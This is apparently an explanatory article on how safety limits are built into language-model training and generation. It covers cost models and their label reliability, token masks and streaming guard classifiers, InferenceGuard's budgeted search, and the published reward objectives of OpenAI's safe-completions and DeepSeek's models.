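These methods help a model meet its limit more exactly, but the limit still applies to a cost model's score, and meeting it more exactly does not make the labels behind that score more reliable. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still tests its constrained algorithm with the reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project. In Dai and colleagues' own tests, that cost model classified about 86 per cent of replies correctly as safe or harmful and ranked 70 per cent of pairs correctly. The crowdworkers who labelled its training data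 agreed with one another on safety about 67 per cent of the time.

### Blocking tokens and carrying a budget

A program that runs a language model can block a token by setting its probability to zero, much as an action mask blocks a robot's turn into the yard. Developers already use such masks for purposes other than safety. During training, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) excludes very unlikely tokens when the model generates text and applies the same mask when it updates the policy. Otherwise the two steps would use different sets of actions, which makes training unstable.

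Masks are less useful for preventing harm, because few tokens are harmful on their own. The word "match" may appear in a football report or in instructions for a bomb. Some systems therefore run a classifier on the partial reply. The classifier in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) labels each new token as safe, unsafe or controversial based on the text so far, and the surrounding system can interrupt the reply. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compares several such classifiers, counting a reply as unsafe if the classifier flags it at any point. Interrupting the reply is similar to ending a robot's episode when it violates a constraint, except that the interruption protects the user directly and the language model need not learn from it.

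*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces InferenceGuard, which adapts the budget variable from Sauté RL to text and leaves the language model's parameters unchanged. A cost model scores the partial reply as it grows, and InferenceGuard subtracts the cost from the budget.

The method writes in blocks of several tokens:

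1. The language model samples a number of possible continuations.
2. A small network reads the language model's internal state and the remaining budget. It predicts whether the finished reply will stay within budget and how good it will be.
3. The program gives a large penalty to continuations that seem likely to exceed the budget, keeps the best of the rest and repeats the process.
4. If every continuation fails, the program samples again. This time it blocks each token that a failed continuation used at the same position.

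The last step can block harmless words, since its purpose is to make new attempts differ from the failed ones. Working in blocks also matters. Ji and colleagues found that adding the budget to methods that choose one token at a time was ineffective, because the budget has no influence until it runs out, and by then those methods cannot change the tokens they have already chosen.

### What "almost surely" means here

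Ji and colleagues prove that the almost-sure guarantee in Sauté RL, which holds for the optimal policy under an infinite penalty, extends to text generation. Their proof also assumes that the language model's internal state contains all the information needed to predict later costs.

The program only approximates that policy. With a budget of 10, InferenceGuard kept 91.04 per cent of Alpaca-7B's replies within budget. With Beaver-7B-v3, a model already trained with Safe RLHF, it kept all of them within budget. The search can choose only among continuations that the language model produces, so it works better with a model that already tends to write safe ones. Ji and colleagues left to future work attacks by users who try to trick the model.

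Even a perfect search would guarantee only that the cost model's total stays within budget. "Almost surely" accounts for the randomness in choosing tokens, but not for errors in the cost model. This experiment used the cost model from Safe RLHF both to supply the safety cost and to determine the safety rate, so the 100 per cent figure would not reveal that model's mistakes.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 candidate replies, of which 100 are harmful, and a judge misclassifies 15 per cent of the harmful replies and 15 per cent of the safe ones. If the program discards every reply that the judge considers harmful, 765 safe replies and 15 harmful ones remain, so 1.9 per cent of the replies that passed the judge are harmful. The share could be higher if the program then chooses the most helpful candidates, because a harmful reply that the judge missed may be more helpful than a cautious one.

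A robot's collision sensor and a judge of unsafe text can both fail, but engineers can test the sensor against collisions that anyone can see. The judge is usually checked against another set of human labels or another model, and people disagree about borderline cases. A safety guarantee for a language model therefore always depends on the judge, and testing the judge on new prompts can matter more than tightening the guarantee.

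### What developers have published

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public account of a safety reward from a leading developer. It describes a method that OpenAI used in GPT-5. One reward model scores a reply's helpfulness h from 0 to 1, and another scores its safety s from 0 to 1. The reward is h × s.

The stated aim is to be as helpful as possible within the constraints of a safety policy, but the formula sets no minimum for s. It can be rewritten as h − h(1 − s), which subtracts a penalty of 1 − s, weighted by the reply's helpfulness. A reply with s = 0 earns nothing, however helpful it is. When s is between 0 and 1, greater helpfulness can make up for lower safety. For example, a reply with h = 0.9 and s = 0.7 earns 0.63, more than a fully compliant reply with h = 0.6.

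In a controlled comparison on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, a model trained this way was safer than one trained to refuse on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on openly malicious requests. A reasoning model graded the responses, and the researchers report similar findings from human reviewers. The method's description includes no cost limit or Lagrange multiplier.

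The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes more of its algorithms. The objective in *DeepSeek-V3.2* combines clipping relative to the latest policy with a KL penalty relative to a reference model. DeepSeek found that a weak KL penalty, or none, could work better for mathematics. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training specialist models with reinforcement learning, then training a single model to imitate more than ten of them. The second stage minimises a weighted sum of KL divergences from the specialists, which makes closeness to other models the goal rather than a restriction on it.

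For tasks without a checkable answer, *DeepSeek-V4* replaces the usual reward model with the language model itself, which grades its own replies against written criteria. Training improves its writing and grading together. This may make the grading better informed, but a weakness in the network could affect both the reply and its grade. Neither report's account of these algorithms includes a separate safety cost with a limit.

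Safety limits with Lagrange multipliers are therefore well documented in academic work, mostly on small models, but not in these developers' accounts of their main models. Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published the full training objectives of their current Claude and Gemini models, so outsiders cannot tell whether these objectives include a safety limit, a penalty or both.
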